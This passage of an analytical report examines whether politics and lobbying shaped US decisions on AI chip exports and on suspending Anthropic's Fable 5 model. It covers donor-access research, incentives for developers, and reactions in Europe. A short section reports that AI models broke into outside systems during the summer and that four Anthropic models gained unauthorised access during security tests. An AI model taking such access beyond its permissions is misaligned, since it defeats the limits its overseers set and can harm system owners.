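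By 8 December the House's defence bill contained three sets of limits on exports of chips and chipmaking machines: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If Congress passes them, Nvidia's access to the president will matter less, because Huang will also have to persuade Congress.

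Anthropic had opposed Nvidia on chip export controls for more than a year. In spring 2025 it called for tighter controls and described smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate "rather than tell tall tales". At the hearing in December 2026, Huang said he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. In January 2026, after Trump's decision on the H200, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

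The AI companies had commercial interests of their own, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who are short of chips, and Microsoft and Amazon buy the chips that the GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia to offer to American buyers first. But Amodei probably meant what he said, because he was criticising Nvidia, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, and a president whose officials could hurt his company.

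### A restriction eased for a price

The Commerce Department treated chips for China more leniently than it treated Anthropic's models. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it licensed 879,000 chips for Chinese companies. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons, from using Fable 5 without a licence. Officials could justify the difference on the grounds that the H200 was an older product, while Fable 5 was one of the most capable models in the world. But Chinese developers can use H200s to train their own models, which the US government cannot switch off.

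The chipmakers also got a fairer process in one respect. Since January 2026 they have been able to read the licence criteria in the Federal Register, whereas Anthropic had to work out in daily meetings what officials wanted.

Most of what Anthropic promised to get its models back related to the danger officials had cited, but Nvidia's payment did nothing to address the risk of a Chinese supercomputer. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving the next licence.

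## What data on lobbying, donations and political connections show

In each of the AI cases, a company's money or contacts could have changed a decision, but the record seldom shows whether they did. Public filings show how much the companies spend. Social scientists have tested what such spending achieves, though mostly in Congress and trade policy rather than in AI.

### Lobbying by AI companies

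OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the watchdog group POGO's review of disclosures, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

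Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any of them, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives figures for the first half of the year. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

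Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the half-year when the Pentagon excluded it and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its models. It probably hired lobbyists partly because it was in trouble, so simply matching spending to outcomes might wrongly suggest that lobbying harms a company.

The totals are also little help in explaining any single decision. A company discloses the subjects it lobbied on but reports one sum for all of them, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills before Congress alone. The disclosures also omit much of the contact that mattered in the AI cases, because a chief executive who occasionally phones the president does not count as a lobbyist.

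### Election spending on both sides

Most of the AI industry's money in the November midterms came through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and federal rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

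AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all House and Senate races, as counted in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

Earle (2026), in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, which Earle calls a super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the group as a nonprofit linked to the Public First network and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate, Alex Bores, though that money may have come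 from other donors. Even a restricted gift can help with elections indirectly if it pays for work that the group would otherwise have funded from its reserves.

Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was the main focus of both networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not clearly give Leading the Future an ally.

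After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The largest such expenditure, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

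Election results could understate the effect of campaign spending, because legislators who saw $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill to avoid similar spending against them. But these campaigns were for seats in Congress, while the president and his officials made the decisions about Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Gifts to Trump's committees, such as those that critics linked to the Pentagon's AI contracts, are more relevant to those decisions.

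### Whether donors get meetings

Politicians tend to meet people who agree with them, and those people also tend to donate, so a politician who meets many donors may be responding to shared views rather than to money. Kalla and Broockman used an experiment to separate these two explanations in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In summer 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, to request a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district about a dozen of the group's members had agreed to attend, and all of them had donated to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the others that they were "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical.

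The member of Congress or the chief of staff took the meeting in 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%), compared with 3 of the 127 others (2.4%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but the counts are small, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The two groups of offices were about equally likely to grant some kind of meeting. The main difference was that donors got to see more senior people when the office knew about their donations.

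Kalla and Broockman did not show that the meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from both groups, which is too few to reveal an effect either way. The experiment also could not show why donors did better. Staff may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

Donations do not seem to improve access everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The results are compatible because answering a records request is a legal duty, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

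Kalla and Broockman expect donations to increase access to officials more for wealthy donors than for members of a grassroots group. That may be less true of frontier AI companies than of most others, because officials already need to talk to their heads. Amodei, who had not supported Trump, negotiated directly with cabinet secretaries. Donations probably matter more for start-ups and campaign groups that want to meet the same officials but have nothing those officials urgently need.

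### Contacts and expertise

Companies can also pay for access by hiring lobbyists who know the relevant politicians. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 to test whether clients pay more for contacts or for knowledge. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, and as a specialist if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues.

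Other things being equal, clients paid 8 to 10% more for work by a team with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5% more for a team with a relevant specialist. On an average filing of $63,200, a connection added about $5,000 to $6,300. When a legislator changed committees, for example from health to defence, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on the new committee's issues. Lobbyists who mainly sold their knowledge of health care would have had less reason to switch.

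Politicians were apparently more willing to listen to someone from the opposite party who knew the subject. About 26% of the specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the generalists.

Lobbying fees reflect what clients thought a lobbyist's contacts were worth, and clients can be wrong. Clients can also value contacts for honest reasons, such as the lobbyist knowing which arguments will persuade a legislator. In the AI cases, the same person often has both connections and expertise. Nvidia's Jensen Huang knows Trump well and also knows more about chips than almost anyone in government, so if he persuades Trump, it is very hard to tell how much was due to his knowledge and how much to their relationship.

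### Donations and tariff exemptions

A study of tariffs is closer to the AI cases because it examines how officials in Trump's first administration treated individual companies. From 2018, the administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the applications alone, with little outside oversight. It said it would consider whether a tariff would harm American interests, whether the product was available elsewhere, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

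Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 tariff exemption applications from publicly traded companies to the companies' political spending in the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs. The office approved 14.6% of the applications. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much spending typically varied among companies) in donations to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. An increase of one standard deviation in lobbying raised the chance of approval by 2.15 points.

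According to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024), about $35,000 in donations from a company's political committee and executives was enough to gain the 3.9-point increase in the chance of approval. Fotak and colleagues estimated from share prices that an approval was worth about $51 million to a typical company, so $35,000 would have brought an expected gain of roughly $2 million per application. If the return was really that high, it is odd that companies did not give far more. Fotak and colleagues suggest that companies hold back for fear of backing the losing party and suffering for it later.

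The penalty for Democratic donors is the most revealing result because it suggests that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. Companies that lobby may do better because they give officials useful information, but that would not explain why Democratic donors did worse.

These donations were not randomly assigned, however, so an unmeasured difference between Republican and Democratic donors could still explain part of the pattern. Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis without Republican-leaning states and without the industries that donate most, and controlled for product type and companies' exposure to political risk. The donation results held up, but the lobbying result disappeared in several of these tests.

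The office still applied its official criteria, and it almost never approved applications for products that China had marked as strategic, whoever submitted them. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending the office would have approved about 930 applications instead of 1,024. They found no advantage for companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration, but companies that hired lobbyists with ties to his administration did better.

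The same administration ran a separate exemption process for its steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled those requests, posted them publicly and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Across 14,671 requests, Fotak and colleagues found no link between political spending and approval. They credit the greater transparency and oversight, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that Commerce approved nearly 89% of the requests, so companies had less need of political favours.

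### Why the tariff study could detect favouritism

The tariff programme was unusually easy to study, for these reasons:

1. Thousands of companies asked for the same thing on similar forms, so researchers could compare applications for similar products from companies with different politics.
2. One office made every decision under one set of criteria, so differences in outcome could not come from two agencies applying different rules.
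3. The office recorded its refusals as well as its approvals.
4. Companies had made their donations before they knew about the tariffs, so they could not have been paying for exemptions.

Favouritism towards donors is hard to detect from a small number of decisions. Suppose officials approve 18.5% of donors' applications and 14.6% of otherwise similar applications from non-donors, roughly the effect that Fotak and colleagues found. With 1,000 applications from each group, donors would win about 185 approvals on average and non-donors about 146. Non-donors would win at least as many approvals as donors only about 1% of the time. With ten applications from each group, they would do so slightly more than half the time.

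There are only about half a dozen AI cases, and different officials decided them under different laws and for different reasons. There is also no list of restrictions that officials considered and dropped, so nobody can count the companies that avoided restrictions.

Even a perfect record of these decisions would not be enough to show why officials treated Anthropic more harshly. Its leaders had not backed Trump, but it was also the company that refused the Pentagon's contract clause and the first to release a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. Any of these differences could explain the treatment, and statistics could separate their effects only if there were other companies that, for example, had refused the clause but donated generously to Trump.

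Chip export licences would suit the method better, because one bureau now decides many applications under published criteria. But the approvals disclosed so far cover only chips from Nvidia and AMD, which officials have treated alike.

### Exemptions and enforcement since 2025

Evidence from Trump's second term is cruder. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) tracked the federal corporate investigations and lawsuits that the administration inherited from President Biden. In the first year, agencies cancelled or froze enforcement against 166 corporations. Public Citizen, a consumer group highly critical of the administration, found that 55 of them, a third, had ties to the administration. Of the 55, 31 had donated to Trump's inauguration or to the White House ballroom, 17 had inside connections, such as people who had moved between the company and the administration, and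 12 had hired closely allied lobbyists. Some had more than one kind of tie.

These numbers cover only the companies that benefited. To show favouritism, a researcher would also need to know how many companies still facing enforcement had similar ties. The ties made no visible difference if a third of those companies had them too, but a share of only a tenth would be strong grounds for suspicion. Even then, company size could also explain the gap, because large companies are more likely both to donate and to have good lawyers.

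The 2025 tariffs have produced similar stories about individual companies. Talking Points Memo's *Politically Connected Firms Benefit From Trump Tariff Exemptions Amid Secrecy, Confusion* describes an exemption for PET resin, the plastic in drinks bottles, that helped Reyes Holdings. The company's billionaire owners have donated mostly to Republicans, and one of them met Trump privately at Mar-a-Lago after the 2016 election. But the exemption also helped every other company that buys the resin, whatever its politics, much as the easing of restrictions on Nvidia's chips helped AMD.

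### Research on AI policy itself

Early research on companies' influence over AI policy relied mostly on expert opinion. Of the 17 experts in Wei and colleagues' 2024 study, 15 described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly worried that industry would obtain weak regulation or none at all. That concern fits the lobbying over the review order fairly well, but it does not cover a government punishing one developer or taking a share of a chipmaker's sales.

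Later researchers have relied more on documents. Birhane and colleagues' list of capture patterns provides more detailed terms for industry tactics. Tran and colleagues went further by testing a specific theory of influence against a large body of public comments, which was not possible with the interviews.

None of these studies measured whether officials changed a decision. To measure this, researchers could collect companies' requests about a draft rule, including those that officials rejected, and compare them with every change in the final text. A small comparison of this kind is possible for the review order, because the May draft leaked and reporters learned how short a review window companies had wanted. But it would cover only one change to one order, and it would also have to include security officials' requests.

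### How much weight the AI cases can bear

The tariff study makes it somewhat more plausible that politics affected the AI decisions. It found that US officials used a technical trade programme for both favours and punishment under the same president, in a process that gave them wide discretion and little oversight.

But the effects were modest. For a company that gave Republicans one standard deviation more than average, the chance of approval rose from about 14.6% to 18.5%. Assuming the extra donations never hurt such a company, they explain about one in five of its approvals. For a company that gave Democrats one standard deviation more than average, the extra donations explain about one in 26 of its refusals, because officials refused most applications anyway. So even where researchers have good evidence of favouritism, most decisions would probably have gone the same way without it.

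The effect could be larger in AI, where donors have given millions of dollars and the president sometimes decides personally, or smaller where security agencies strongly object to a product. The research can't establish which is true, so the evidence from each case should carry more weight than the general pattern.

For Anthropic, the evidence from its own case is already stronger than any statistical average. Posts and memoranda by officials persuaded Judge Lin that those officials had punished the company for its speech, and the tariff study adds only a little to that evidence. Donations did not spare OpenAI the limits on GPT-5.6, as one would expect if money makes favorable decisions more likely but does not guarantee them.

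Nvidia's case most resembles the tariff exemptions, since the company wanted relief from a trade restriction. The research supports the suspicion that political ties can help a company get such relief, but Huang's reported $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration is the kind of donation for which Fotak and colleagues found no advantage. Their comparison with the steel tariffs suggests that decisions officials make without published criteria deserve closer scrutiny, so there is more reason to question how Nvidia got its H20 licences in August 2025 than to question the H200 licences that Commerce granted after publishing a rule.

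## Effects on investors, developers and allied governments

Half a dozen decisions are too few to prove favouritism, but companies and foreign governments can react without proof. A developer that fears a sudden suspension can delay its next model, and a customer abroad can buy from a supplier outside the United States.

Kydland and Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that always chooses what looks best at the time can do worse than one bound by a rule. For example, before a new drug exists, the government wants to promise its inventor a patent monopoly so that somebody will develop it. Once the drug exists, patients would gain if the government broke the promise and let any factory make it. Drug companies expect this, so they won't develop the drug unless something prevents the government from breaking the promise. The government in this example is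 not corrupt, and its later decision makes sense taken by itself. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it also affects tax rates and monetary policy, according to the background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004).

In the 1990s, Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller applied similar reasoning to telephone companies in five countries. A telephone network is expensive and its owner cannot move it, so officials can change the terms once the company has built it. Levy and Spiller argued that private companies would invest for the long term only where courts, laws that are hard to change, or detailed licences restrained officials from acting arbitrarily.

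Like a telephone company building a network, the developer of a frontier model has already spent the money when officials decide whether customers may use it. Unlike a network, a model earns most of its money within months, so even a three-week suspension takes up a noticeable part of its commercial life. But the developer can still use its chips to run other models during that time, as Anthropic did in June.

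### What a risk of suspension does to a developer's choices

Suppose a developer spends $800 million on a model that will earn $1 billion before rivals overtake it. Its profit is $200 million, a return of 25%. A suspension would cost it half its earnings, or $500 million. If there is a 10% chance that officials will suspend the model for reasons the developer can neither predict nor control, its expected profit falls to $150 million and its return to just under 19%. At a 40% chance, its expected profit is zero.

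Developers have a stronger commercial reason to test their models for safety if testing makes suspension less likely. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $500 million, and $20 million of extra safety testing would cut the chance of suspension from 10% to 2%. The testing would reduce the developer's expected loss by $40 million, which is twice what it costs. If officials are just as likely to suspend a well-tested model, the developer no longer has this reason to do the testing.

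Now suppose the developer finds a flaw in its model after launch. If it does not disclose the flaw, there is a 10% chance that an outsider finds it and officials suspend the model.

| What the developer does | How officials respond | Chance of suspension | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw | They follow a published rule that allows time for repairs | 2% | $10 million |
| Reports the flaw | They decide unpredictably | 30% | $150 million |
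| Keeps quiet | They act only if an outsider finds the flaw | 10% | $50 million |

The developer is better off reporting the flaw under the published rule, but better off keeping quiet when officials are unpredictable, which is worse for everyone the flaw might hurt. The example leaves out fines and the developer's conscience, either of which could lead it to report the flaw anyway.

### Investors and customers

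Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI safety and its dealings with policymakers could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The warning appeared in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it made public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic added that it might face enforcement that similar competitors would not, and mentioned investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. The filing does not name President Trump. Anthropic also told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

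Anthropic also warned that the government could reimpose export restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier version of the prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the company's fight with the Pentagon.

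These warnings are weak evidence that investors or customers have reacted. Every company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its risks, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote ones, because shareholders may sue over one it omitted. Anthropic's lawyers were especially thorough, with a risk section that runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and includes the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

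Better-connected companies publish similar warnings. Elon Musk's SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business, and that it could lose existing and future work if those relationships deteriorated (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026)). Musk was one of Trump's largest donors, so such a warning does not show that officials are hostile to a company.

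Anthropic's warning to investors is more informative than SpaceX's. SpaceX was worried about losing the government as an important customer. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was mostly worried about the government's power over its sales to everyone else. Anthropic also claimed that officials may treat its rivals more gently, which is more specific than a general warning about policy changes. But Anthropic was already accusing the government of retaliation in court, so its lawyers were very unlikely to tell investors anything different.

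In late May, less than three months after the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to AI Directory. The designation evidently did not deter investors, though they might have paid more without it. The export order came two weeks later. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors now had to ask whether the valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that investors should have expected government intervention in such a powerful technology. He predicted that Anthropic and the government would reconcile within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. Anthropic nevertheless went ahead with its plans to sell shares.

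American customers did not leave in large numbers either. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks spending by more than 50,000 US businesses. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of them paid for Anthropic's products in April. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put the share at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Ramp's lead economist reportedly said that Anthropic's best month was the one in which the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, so the publicity may even have helped.

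Ramp's figures count businesses that pay Anthropic any amount, so they would not reflect a customer halving its spending. They also cover only American businesses, while the export order was aimed at foreigners. In the month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributed this to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol. Some businesses may also have hesitated to build products on a model that had already become unavailable once, but spending data can't separate the effect of that worry from the effect of price.

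### Developers who asked for rules

Many technology executives had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, but by the end of June some of them wanted formal regulation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes unnamed executives at frontier AI companies who thought the administration's case-by-case decisions were more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. One called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

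Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents leading AI companies, made the same case under his own name. He told Politico that there was "a real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing a coordinated campaign to establish one by executive order or law. He also warned that companies would keep getting unpredictable treatment unless they agreed on a standard approach to safety. The White House responded that Trump's goal was American dominance in AI, and pointed to faster permits for AI infrastructure and his order against state AI laws.

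This change of mind is better evidence than the share-sale filing, because the executives were asking for something they had paid to avoid. Stigler would have pointed out that large companies can also gain from formal rules that smaller rivals find expensive to follow, but that was just as true in 2025, when these companies wanted less regulation. The difference by late June was that officials had shut down one company's models and limited the release of another's.

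Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, criticised the administration for dismissing the risks and then having to act without experts or preparation. He called its approach "almost vibes-based" in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He also said it amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was too pessimistic, as Fable 5 returned within days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the following week.

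#### Caution about criticising officials

An adviser to several frontier AI companies told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Industry representatives feared that the White House might respond with export controls if they pressed too hard for clear rules. The executives who complained did so anonymously, while Lekas, who speaks for many companies, gave his name. If companies are afraid to object, officials will hear less about the mistakes in their policies.

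However, the largest developers have not stayed quiet out of fear. OpenAI publicly opposed making the GPT-5.6 arrangement permanent while complying with it, and Anthropic told investors that it would keep speaking out.

Companies may instead try to buy goodwill. In early July the technology analyst Evans (2026) noted reports that Sam Altman had suggested offering the US government a stake to clear political obstacles. If the reports are right, such an offer is much closer to the payments McChesney described than to a safety measure. Evans thought the security concerns were real, but wrote that the process of restricting and then restoring Anthropic's models had "no due process or repeatability".

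#### Willingness to share models and flaws

Developers became more willing to show officials their models. OpenAI accepted extra government testing of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised earlier access and faster reports of serious bypasses. In *License to model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the new review, because the threat of immediate export controls lay behind the review. The threat may therefore have given officials better information, at least about models nearing release.

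It is harder to tell whether companies now hide flaws, as the example above would predict, because outsiders cannot count the flaws that companies keep to themselves. Companies kept disclosing serious incidents, including the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. These disclosures are only weak evidence against the prediction, since OpenAI's incident had a victim that could have gone public, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such incidents.

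The June order also changed the incentives for people who find flaws in other companies' models. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a bypass is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic, but it also told the Treasury secretary, and Anthropic's best models were offline the next day. Researchers who only want a flaw fixed may now hesitate to tell officials, while companies that want to hurt a competitor have more reason to do so.

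### Allied governments

The export order treated US allies the same as adversaries. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also had to negotiate with Washington over a private company's product. Foreign governments now needed access to US officials too, and Britain's close alliance with the United States was not enough to get it an exemption.

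The EU probably lost an offer of access to Mythos rather than a tool it was already using, though accounts differ. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The Next Web lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies the order cut off, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion a few days earlier. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, a less reliable source, reports that the agency did not yet have working access in early June.

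Both Washington and Anthropic were obstacles to access. In May, when Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, the European Commission had spent weeks asking for access without success, as The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported.

European officials still objected to the order. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, wanted Europe to keep cooperating with the United States on technology, but warned that limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position by feeding fears that critical technology could be "switched on and off" from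 abroad (Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). French politicians used stronger language. The leftist leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and others called for more support for the French AI developer Mistral.

Europe had begun trying to depend less on American technology before the order. The Commission presented a package of measures on chips, AI and cloud computing at the start of June (Church, 2026, *The European Commission's tech sovereignty proposal and the move to digital deglobalisation*). The order seems to have reinforced a view that Washington was unreliable, as the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says.

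Chatham House, a London think tank, expected many allies to welcome the end of the controls but said the reversals were "not a win for security". It wrote that unpredictable policy confuses markets and is bad for investors, though it offered no market data and Anthropic's fundraising shows little sign of such an effect. It argued more convincingly that a ban on foreign users also shuts out allied governments' AI safety institutes, whose tests help everyone, including US officials, judge how dangerous a model is. The UK institute had provided some of the best public evidence on how Mythos compared with GPT-5.5.

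#### The programme to promote American AI

The order also undercut a programme that Trump himself had created in July 2025 to sell American AI abroad as ready-made packages of infrastructure, tools and models. Companies that the government selects get faster export licence reviews, diplomatic help and priority for federal credit. Applications were due on 30 June 2026, the same day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic.

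A foreign government that buys such a package has to trust that it will keep working. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that officials' readiness to remove the best models from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed they no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, thought that the order might be a one-off and that the programme still had advantages, but that companies would need a backup in case part of a package became unavailable. A White House spokesman defended the order as part of balancing innovation and national security.

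#### Other suppliers

Foreign developers saw an opportunity in the order. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats these launches as responses to the order. Sakana's advertising surely was, but Z.ai must have started building its model before the order.

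Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many models, so its customers can switch more easily than most. They published the figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so the order can explain very little of an increase that began in 2024.

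In August Senate Democrats blamed the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach" for American companies' move to cheaper Chinese models, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Ramp's data show a slower change. In July 6.1% of businesses that used AI paid for platforms that offer open models, some of them Chinese, up only 0.2 percentage points from June. Companies buying AI for the first time still chose American developers. Ramp found that heavy users were turning to open models to save money, which they would probably have done even without the export order.

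Customers abroad had more reason to leave. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, claimed that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic sources", but gave no figures. Past export controls are better evidence. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American limits on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and other products encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Such changes take years, so a small effect by the end of 2026 would not prove that the order did no lasting harm. Surveying foreign buyers repeatedly over several years about their trust in US oversight would be a better test than early sales figures.

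### The case for acting quickly

Officials can't write a rule for every danger in advance. When Amazon found the bypass, nobody had a tested procedure for withdrawing a model, and waiting to write one would have left Fable 5 available. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is exactly the kind of technology they are meant to control. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, agree that a model like Mythos could give a hostile user real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Reinsch adds that technology leaks matter more now because China is a much more capable competitor than earlier rivals were, and that no technical repair is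 permanent.

These are good reasons to let officials act before they are certain, but officials can still be predictable when they do. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers choose the responses beforehand. For example, officials could have announced in May that they would ask for a one-week pause if the NSA confirmed a serious bypass. They would still have had to judge which bypasses were serious, but Anthropic and its customers would have known what to expect.

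Reversals can also be a good sign, because keeping a mistaken restriction would make policy stable but wrong. Lutnick lifted this restriction after 18 days, but other developers could have learned more from the reversal if he had explained which evidence changed his mind. His letter credited Anthropic's promises to cooperate, from which other developers can infer little about how safe a model has to be.

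The best argument for the June order is that it may deter careless releases. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best models for weeks will probably check its safeguards more thoroughly and talk to officials sooner. Ball thought the administration was probably overreacting but was glad that it had begun to take AI safety seriously. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is consistent with deterrence, although the release followed a direct request from the White House.

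Deterrence makes models safer only if developers know what officials consider careless. Anthropic tested Fable 5 extensively before launch, but officials shut it down and restored it after the company promised to cooperate. A rival could reasonably conclude that good relations with the Commerce Department protect a release better than more testing does.

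## Legal safeguards against decisions made through private access

Good relations with officials matter less when officials have to explain their decisions and a court can review the explanation. American law normally provides for both, but export controls are largely exempt and the president's own decisions are hard to challenge.

### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most decisions by federal agencies. Before making a general rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft and take public comments, which is called informal rulemaking. People harmed by a final decision can usually sue, and a court can strike the decision down as "arbitrary" if the agency did not explain it reasonably. The court considers the reasons officials gave at the time and the evidence in their file, so government lawyers can't defend the decision later with a new reason.

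The stated reason for a decision also has to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the commerce secretary's plan to ask about citizenship on the census. The Court accepted that he had the power to ask the question, but it found his reason contrived because the evidence did not support his claim that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights.

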